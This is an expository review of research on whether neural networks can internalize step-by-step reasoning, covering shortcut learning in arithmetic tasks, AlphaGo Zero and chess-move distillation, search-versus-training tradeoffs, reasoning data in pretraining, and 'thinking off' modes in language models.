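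### Why depth matters more for five objects

These results seem to conflict with Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments on the even permutations of five objects (A5), where adding layers was far more efficient than adding width. Tsilivis and colleagues do not discuss the contrast, so the explanation below is an inference from both sets of results.

Counters and S3 are solvable, so each has a shortcut with a fixed number of layers, and longer sequences need only a wider network. A5 is not solvable, and tracking it is probably outside TC0, so a fixed number of layers with polynomial width is unlikely to be enough for sequences of every length.

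Length also matters. Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted line for six-layer networks gives a width of about 600 for 25 permutations, compared with 840,000 for 100, so a shallow network of ordinary width could probably handle even A5 at the length Tsilivis and colleagues used. The training also differed, since the A5 models had a target at every position and did not start from written steps.

If this explanation is right, shallow networks should fail to internalize A5 on sequences of 100 or more updates, while deeper ones may succeed. Testing this could separate the effect of the task from that of the training method.

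### Totals the network has rarely seen

The internalized counters were less reliable on out-of-distribution inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues kept the sequences the same length but made large numbers more common. Networks that wrote out their steps did almost as well as before, but far fewer of the internalized ones stayed above 95% accuracy. In two runs they followed in detail, on counters modulo 3 and 4, accuracy on the skewed inputs fell as training removed more of the chain.

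They suspect that one small network has difficulty learning to take the remainder of a sum of many numbers reliably when its training inputs are spread evenly. Modulo 7, the training inputs average 3, so 25 of them add up to about 75, and roughly 95% of the totals lie between 55 and 95. The skewed inputs average 4.8 and add up to about 120. A network that adds everything before taking the remainder has had almost no training on such totals.

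A network that writes its steps does not have this problem. It only adds the current state to the next input, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 possible pairs, all of which appear many times in training. An internalized network that still did these additions one after another should be equally robust. Its failure on skewed inputs therefore suggests that it uses a different method, although its internal copy of the steps could also be inaccurate.

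More layers improved accuracy on skewed inputs when counting modulo 2, but deeper networks still did poorly on such inputs when counting modulo 3 and 5. Liu and colleagues found that the shortcuts their transformers learned also failed on sequences of unfamiliar length. When they instead trained transformers to write out the intermediate states, the models learned the step-by-step method.

### Steps that do run through the layers

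In other experiments, networks do seem to work through the steps layer by layer. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on problems such as "a=1+4, d=5−a, c=1+d, c?", with all arithmetic modulo 23. The model answered directly and never saw a written solution. Its training problems had one to five steps, always listed in the order of the calculation.

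The model solved all the new problems of up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven. To find out how, Lin and colleagues changed a number in a problem and copied the resulting vectors, a few at a time, into a run on the original problem. The copied vectors affected the answer most at the end of each equation, and in higher layers for later equations, forming a diagonal on the grid. When they changed the numbers but kept the result of the second equation the same, the effect faded from that point on. Later layers therefore seem to have used that result rather than the original numbers.

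Limiting attention gave similar evidence. Each equation took six tokens. When each position could attend only to the latest six tokens, the model could no longer solve the problems, but a slightly longer window quickly restored its accuracy. The model needed the previous result but not direct access to all the earlier equations.

Twelve layers are enough to compute one step per layer in problems of this length, but a four-layer network with 25 updates has to use another method. The fixed order of the equations also helps, because each equation uses the result of the one just before it.

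A second model, trained on the same equations in shuffled order, solved only about 40% of the five-step problems. Most of its errors came from equations that subtract a variable, such as b = 3 − a. The table shows its accuracy when the test problems were in the normal order.

| Steps | No variable subtracted | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 83% | 35% |
| 4 | 100% | 33% | 8% |
| 5 | 92% | 20% | 4% |

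Lin and colleagues conclude that the model trained on shuffled equations had learned a shortcut, which was to string the numbers together with their signs. For a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, it can compute 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9 without working out a or b. If the second equation is b = 10 − a, the 6 and the 2 need minus signs, and the correct sum is 10 − 6 − 2 + 4 = 6. The model's accuracy was similar when it was tested on problems in reverse or random order, as we would expect if it mostly ignored the order. The model trained on a fixed order had learned the steps instead, and its accuracy hardly depended on how many variables were subtracted. The survey by Pan and colleagues is therefore misleading when it describes a single shortcut that worked until the researchers shuffled the equations.

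A correct parallel method exists for equations in the normal order. Each number's sign depends on how many later equations subtract the running result, much as each shift in S3 depends on the swaps before it. The shuffled model's failure on these problems therefore shows only that it learned a cruder rule that worked on many of its training examples, not that direct answers are impossible.

Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in four large models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When GPT-4o answered three-step problems directly, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, so the number of steps alone is a poor guide to which problems a model can answer directly.

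### Do the old steps remain visible inside?

If a network still computes the steps it used to write out, researchers should be able to find the results in its vectors. Bai and colleagues found the running sums in a model that had internalized multiplication, although it had only two layers. According to the survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yijiong Yu found intermediate results in models trained to reason without writing, but hardly any in models only told to answer directly.

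Some networks run a procedure both through the layers and across the width. Pan and colleagues describe one that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, a small transformer that finds paths through trees. It climbs one level of the tree per layer and uses extra token positions to work on several parts of the path at once.

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) presents evidence that internalization can make a model more robust. It tests models on pairs of similar questions with opposite answers. In one pair, the first question asks whether higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, and the second asks whether the monsoon season causes both. One question from each pair is in the training data and the other is in the test set, so a model that relies on similar wording will tend to get the test question wrong.

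Wang and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.2-3B on answers alone, a second on written reasoning, and a third on written reasoning that gradually stopped counting toward the training loss. The third model answered 76–90% of questions correctly across three question sets, compared with 69–89% for the second and 52–66% for the first. When they added irrelevant text before the reasoning in the training examples, accuracy fell by an average of 9 points for the third model and 16 for the second.

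Wang and colleagues also compared the models' final-layer vectors at the end of the question, using a measure that equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. The third model scored 0.73–0.89 against the model trained on written reasoning, but only 0.09–0.14 against the one trained on answers alone. They see this as a sign that the third model had internalized the reasoning.

However, their method kept the reasoning in the training text and only stopped rewarding the model for predicting the earlier parts. In the test, the model still wrote reasoning before its answer. The vectors may therefore be similar only because both models were about to write a similar sentence, while the answer-only model was about to write "Yes" or "No".

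## Can data made by slow computation improve fast answers?

Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not improve at mathematics when trained on final answers produced by a slower version of itself. Training a fast system on the results of slow computation has worked much better in board-game programs. These programs search through many possible continuations of a position, and a neural network learns to predict the result without doing the search.

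### Go with and without search

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. Earlier versions first trained on thousands of games between people, but AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played only against itself (DeepMind, 2017).

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how the search trains the network. For each position, the network gives a probability p(a) for every move a, and an estimate v of the result, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. The search then runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows promising moves to a new position, evaluates that position with the network, and updates the average value estimates for the moves that led there. Better moves attract more simulations, so the search bases its own probability π(a) for each move on the number of simulations that start with it. In the simplest setting,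 if 1,200 simulations start with one move and 400 with another, their probabilities are 75% and 25%.

After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. (Another term discourages large weights.) The squared term improves the estimate of the result, and the sum pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produces better targets, so the network keeps learning from a player stronger than itself.

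The final version trained for about 40 days on 29 million games. With five seconds of search per move, it was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The network alone, which played its most probable move without searching, was rated 3,055. By the usual formula, it would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, but the formula is not very reliable for such a large gap.

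Still, the network alone, with one evaluation per move, was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used search to beat the European champion in 2015. The newer network was enough of an improvement over AlphaGo Fan's to almost make up for the lack of search.

Silver and colleagues were surprised by how late in training AlphaGo Zero came to understand ladders. Ladders are forced chases that can cross the whole board, and human players learn them early. AlphaGo Zero may have learned them late because a ladder is a long serial computation. Its outcome can depend on a distant stone, and people check it by following the moves one by one.

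### Fifteen billion labelled moves

Unlike AlphaGo Zero's teacher, which improved along with its network, the teacher in a Google DeepMind chess experiment stayed the same. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from the website Lichess. They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds for each move. This produced 15.3 billion labelled moves and would have taken about 24 years without running evaluations in parallel. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters and 16 layers to predict Stockfish's estimates.

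The table compares the trained model with its teacher and with two programs that learned by playing against themselves, AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero. The ratings come from a tournament among the programs.

| Player | Search | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 (the teacher) | 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | None | 1,992 | 82.0% |
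| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network only | None | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |

The transformer reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. The teacher's rating was lower, at 2,713, but it came from games against other programs, and the transformer reached only 2,299 against such opponents. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the transformer's lower rating against programs: people resign lost games that programs play on, programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings are hard to compare.

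The model can't have memorized most of its answers. About 15% of the positions in ordinary test games also appeared in the training data, mostly positions from openings, and 1.3% of the puzzle positions did.

To choose a move, the model rates each legal move separately, which takes about 30 forward passes for an average position. These passes are independent, so they can run in parallel, which adds width but keeps the depth at 16 layers.

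Its known failures show what it lacks without a search or a memory of the game:

- It sees only the current position, so it cannot tell when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw.
- Its training labels give every forced win the same value of 100%, whether the win takes three moves or ten. The model can therefore wander from one winning plan to another without finishing the game.
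- It makes occasional tactical mistakes, according to a chess master who looked at its games.

Ruoss and colleagues added a rule to handle repetitions. To stop the wandering, they let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when both programs rated all five above 99%. The player therefore used some search, but only in positions that were almost certainly won.

They also compared smaller models with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Models with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 80%, 81% and 80% of a set of puzzles, while those with two and four layers solved 55% and 41%. The models needed some depth, but adding layers beyond eight barely helped, so they probably did not use the extra layers to look further ahead.

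Training on answers worked here but failed for Meta's mathematics. One difference is that the chess model was trained on a single task, with about two million times as many examples as the 7,461 that Meta used. Another likely reason for the different results is that partial knowledge helps in chess. A model that only counts the pieces can predict the winner better than chance, and training can improve it from there. In parity, finding only some of the hidden bits doesn't improve predictions at all.

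In chess, small models that learned to rate every move solved 83% of puzzles, while those that learned only to copy Stockfish's best move solved 66%. Ruoss and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the amount of training data, because each position provides one best move but about 30 ratings.

### Ten times the training, a fifteenth of the search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training it takes to replace search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and saved 2,800 versions from different stages of training. He then tested some of these versions with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move.

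On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search needed for the same playing strength to about a fifteenth, until the search was down to a single position. At that rate, cutting a search from 225 positions to one takes 100 times the training compute, because 225 = 15 × 15.

Whether this saves compute overall depends on how often people use the model. Suppose training takes T units of compute and all the searches over the model's lifetime take S. Ten times as much training adds 9T and saves 14/15 of S, so it reduces total compute if S is more than about 9.6T. Longer training therefore makes sense for a program that will play billions of games, but not for one that will play only a few and can search instead.

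Jones had thought search compute was much less valuable than training compute, so he was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. He thinks the key difference is that search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network's play over all the positions it may meet. The network therefore retains what many positions have in common, and search adds what is particular to the one on the board. In the chess tournament, 400 simulations reduced the share of puzzles that Leela failed from 4.1% to 0.4%. Most puzzles needed no search, but the ones that needed it seem to have depended on details that the network could not work out in one pass.

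The exchange rate may not hold for other tasks. A 9 × 9 board is small enough for the best networks to play almost perfectly with search, and the compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each increase in board size. In chess, the transformer was still about 400 points below Stockfish after training on 15.3 billion labels. Jones did not measure the exchange rate for language models, which have to answer many more kinds of question.

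### Reasoning as data

For language models, the slow computation is usually written reasoning, which developers can use as training data in several ways.

| Method | What the student learns to write | What it writes in use |
|---|---|---|
| Trace distillation | The teacher's reasoning and answer | Reasoning, then the answer |
| Answer distillation | The teacher's answer | The answer |
| Rationales as an extra target | The answer and, as a separate task, an explanation | The answer |

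DeepSeek used trace distillation to derive a family of models from its reasoning model R1. One of them, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is Alibaba's Qwen-32B further trained on text that R1 generated (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025, *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*). The student learned to write long reasoning before its answers, as R1 does, so it still needs many forward passes.

The chess transformer is an example of answer distillation because it was trained on Stockfish's evaluations without the variations Stockfish searched to produce them. Meta's System 2 distillation applied the same method to language models, and it worked for judging replies but not for mathematics.

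Hsieh and colleagues introduced a well-known version of rationale training in 2023. A large model writes an explanation for each training answer, and a small model learns two tasks from the same questions. A label at the start of the input indicates whether to write the answer or the explanation, and training minimizes

answer error + λ × explanation error,

where λ sets the weight of the explanations. In use, the small model receives only the label for answers, so it writes no explanation and takes no extra time. The explanations can still improve direct answers if the two tasks share useful internal features, but nothing forces the network to carry out the explained steps when it answers.

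Later research with a similar aim often tested something else. *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (Do, Doddipatla and Knill, 2025) trained a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters to match the token probabilities of one with 7 billion. On 27 difficult reasoning and language tasks, the student averaged 17.8% before training, 23.1% after training without rationales and 24.4% after training with them. The teacher averaged 47.4%.

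At test time, however, Do and colleagues prompted all the models with worked examples, so the models wrote out their reasoning. The comparison therefore measures how well rationales teach written reasoning. The 1.3-point gain is also small and uneven. Rationales raised the Qwen student's accuracy at tracking seven shuffled objects from 6.0% to 11.6%, but lowered a Llama 2 student's from 17.2% to 14.4%. The Qwen student's score on a multi-step arithmetic test fell from 8.4% before any distillation to 2.0% after training with rationales.

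### Reasoning text in pretraining

These methods adapt an existing model. Developers now also add reasoning text during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, or during mid-training, a later stage with more selective data. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The open model Olmo 3 was trained on thinking traces in mid-training, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano was trained on instruction-style examples in pretraining.

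*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) varied the amount, complexity and diversity of reasoning data in pretraining and fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues report that it found reasoning data in pretraining brings benefits that the same data cannot fully provide in fine-tuning. The examples contained intermediate thoughts as well as answers, so they also taught the models to write out their steps.

Huang and colleagues tested how much reasoning text is best by training small models with different mixtures of general mathematical web pages and worked solutions. Each model had 150 million parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens. The table shows, as perplexity, how well the models predicted the written solutions to GSM8K problems. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

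| Share of worked solutions | Perplexity on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.96 |
| 10% | 5.02 |
| 20% | 4.99 |
| 50% | 5.86 |
| 80% | 8.57 |
| 100% | 1,831 |

Results were best when worked solutions made up 10–20% of the training data. At 100%, performance collapsed because there were only 277 million tokens of worked solutions, so the model trained on the same text about 36 times and overfitted to it. The collapse therefore does not mean that reasoning text is harmful in itself.

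In another test, every model received the same amount of reasoning text, 20% of its training text, but at different times. Perplexity was 5.72 when the reasoning text was present from the start, 6.38 when it was introduced after 60% of training, and 11.14 when it made up the entire last fifth. Reasoning text introduced later was also more concentrated, so these figures do not separate the effect of timing from the effect of concentration.

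None of this shows whether direct answers improve. Perplexity on a written solution falls if the model gets better at predicting the next line of working, even if it could not give the result without that working. A clean experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one with reasoning text and one without, and test each of them both with written steps and with only the final answer. There seems to be no controlled study of this kind at pretraining scale.

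The closest evidence comes from smaller experiments. Tsilivis and colleagues found that models could learn to answer directly from a mixture of examples with full, partial or no chains of thought. This suggests that reasoning text is more likely to help if the training data also contains similar problems with some or all steps left out. If every solution is complete, the model gets no practice in skipping steps.

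### Three digits at a time

Reasoning data can also help by adding facts to the model's weights. Chains of thought often derive the same results repeatedly, and a model that has stored such a result can use it without deriving it.

To multiply two nine-digit numbers, a model that has memorized only the products of single digits has to combine 9 × 9 = 81 products. If it has memorized the product of every pair of three-digit blocks, it can split each number into three blocks and combine only nine products.

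| Digits per block | Stored products | Products to combine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 81 |
| 3 | 1 million | 9 |
| 9 | 10¹⁸ | 1 |

A million products is a lot to memorize but might fit into a large network. To skip the last nine products as well, the model would have to store a trillion times as many. A model can therefore shorten a calculation with relatively little storage, but in practice it can't store enough to skip the calculation entirely.

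The same limit appears in chess. Openings recur in many games, so stored evaluations can cover them, but nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. Likewise, a language model may store the answer to a popular two-step question as a single fact, but this does not help with a new combination of the same steps.

Knowing each fact separately isn't always enough for multi-step reasoning either, even when a model writes out its steps. Huang and colleagues built an artificial world of 512 facts, from 64 entities and 8 relations. A small transformer learned every fact individually, but its examples of multi-step reasoning used only some of them. Each test question required at least one fact that the model had never seen in a reasoning chain. Training on both single facts and chains worked better than training on either alone, because single facts don't teach the model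 to take several steps and the chains leave some facts out.

For a simplified model with many entities, they derived the best weight for single facts in training. It is approximately

1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L(1 − q),

L is the number of steps in a chain and q is the share of facts that never appear in chains. With four steps and half the facts missing, z is 2 and the best weight is 0.58. With ten steps, z is 5 and the weight rises to 0.63. The best weight is always between one third and two thirds.

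According to Huang and colleagues, longer chains call for more single facts because a long chain uses up more of the training budget, which leaves less for covering every fact. Experiments with full transformers mostly showed the same trend, although several mixtures often did about equally well. In all these tasks the model learned to write down each intermediate state, so the formula is a guide to teaching written reasoning and may not apply to direct answers.

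### An empty thinking block

If reasoning data improves direct answers, the effect might appear in a reasoning model with its thinking turned off. Ma and colleagues seem to offer evidence of this. They used a method they call NoThinking, in which they gave R1-Distill-Qwen-32B a thinking block that contained only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" and let it continue from there.

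On two sets of theorem-proving problems, the model did about as well this way as with normal thinking, and wrote 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On competition mathematics and programming, it did worse with one attempt per problem but caught up with many attempts.

NoThinking still lets the model reason in writing before it answers, so it is not direct answering. Ma and colleagues describe the usual output as a long search in the thinking block, followed by a step-by-step solution and then the answer. NoThinking removes the search and keeps the solution, where the model can write intermediate results and read them back. In theorem proving, the required answer is itself a proof, which has to contain steps. On the programming problems, emptying the block hardly reduced the number of tokens, so the model probably did much of its reasoning after the block instead.

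The paper's most striking comparison also depends on the token limit. On the AMC 2023 mathematics competition, NoThinking scored 51.3% and normal thinking 28.9% when both were limited to about 700 tokens. Ma and colleagues forced the model to give its final answer when it reached the limit. A model that was still thinking had to guess, whereas a short worked solution could fit within 700 tokens. With around 3,500 tokens, normal thinking did better on the first attempt.

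The advantage with many attempts depends on how Ma and colleagues count successes. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k replies is correct. If c of n sampled replies are correct, it equals

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. If 8 of 64 replies are correct, a single reply has a 12.5% chance of being right, but a group of eight has a 68% chance of containing a correct one.

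Parallel attempts help only if someone can pick out the correct reply. For formal proofs, which a program can check, NoThinking with many parallel attempts matched or beat normal thinking with a seventh of the delay. For other problems, Ma and colleagues chose the reply in which the model was most confident, which gave better accuracy on a set of olympiad problems with a ninth of the delay. Parallel attempts replaced some of the serial computation with width, but each attempt still contained a chain of steps. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that extra attempts hardly help if each chain is too short.

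Ma and colleagues provide some evidence that reasoning data improves shorter replies. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with an empty thinking block did much better than Qwen-32B-Instruct on two years of AIME competition problems and on programming. Qwen-32B-Instruct is a general model with the same architecture but no special training in long reasoning. Their training also differed in other ways, but learning from R1's long traces may well have improved the distilled model's ordinary worked solutions.

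### What "off" leaves on

Developers often publish separate scores for a model with thinking on and off, and the same question applies to each score. With thinking off, for example, Qwen3 models still wrote far more than their answers, both on AIME problems and in the GSM8K tests by Kalwar and colleagues.

DeepSeek-V3-0324 needs the same check. DeepSeek released it in March 2025, two months after R1, as a model without a separate thinking mode. It can still work through a problem in its reply, so higher mathematics scores would show that it had become better at answering directly only if the test limited the reply to the final answer.

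The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models often reason even when told to go straight to the answer. It cites Zhu and colleagues, who found three kinds of reply to an empty thinking block. Some replies gave the answer directly, some resumed reasoning and closed the thinking block a second time, and others kept reasoning without a second closing marker. An average score for "no thinking" can therefore combine all three kinds.

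Some training methods deliberately use this behaviour. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) adds a phrase to the prompt that suppresses reasoning, but relies on the model to return to longer reasoning on its own when a problem is hard. *AdaptThink* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to open a thinking block and when to write the solution immediately. It found that thinking helped notably only on challenging problems. Its fast option still allows a written solution, so the result shows that easy problems don't need a long search, but doesn't show whether they need any steps.

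The benefit of thinking also depends on the kind of question. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarizes a benchmark in which extra reasoning generally helped with algorithms, graphs, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games. In 72 other domains, including simple factual recall and general knowledge, it helped little or not at all and sometimes made answers worse. A high overall score with thinking off may therefore come partly from questions the model can answer from stored facts. A test of progress in direct answering would need problems that require several dependent steps, in combinations unlikely to appear in the training data, and would have to let the model write only the answer.
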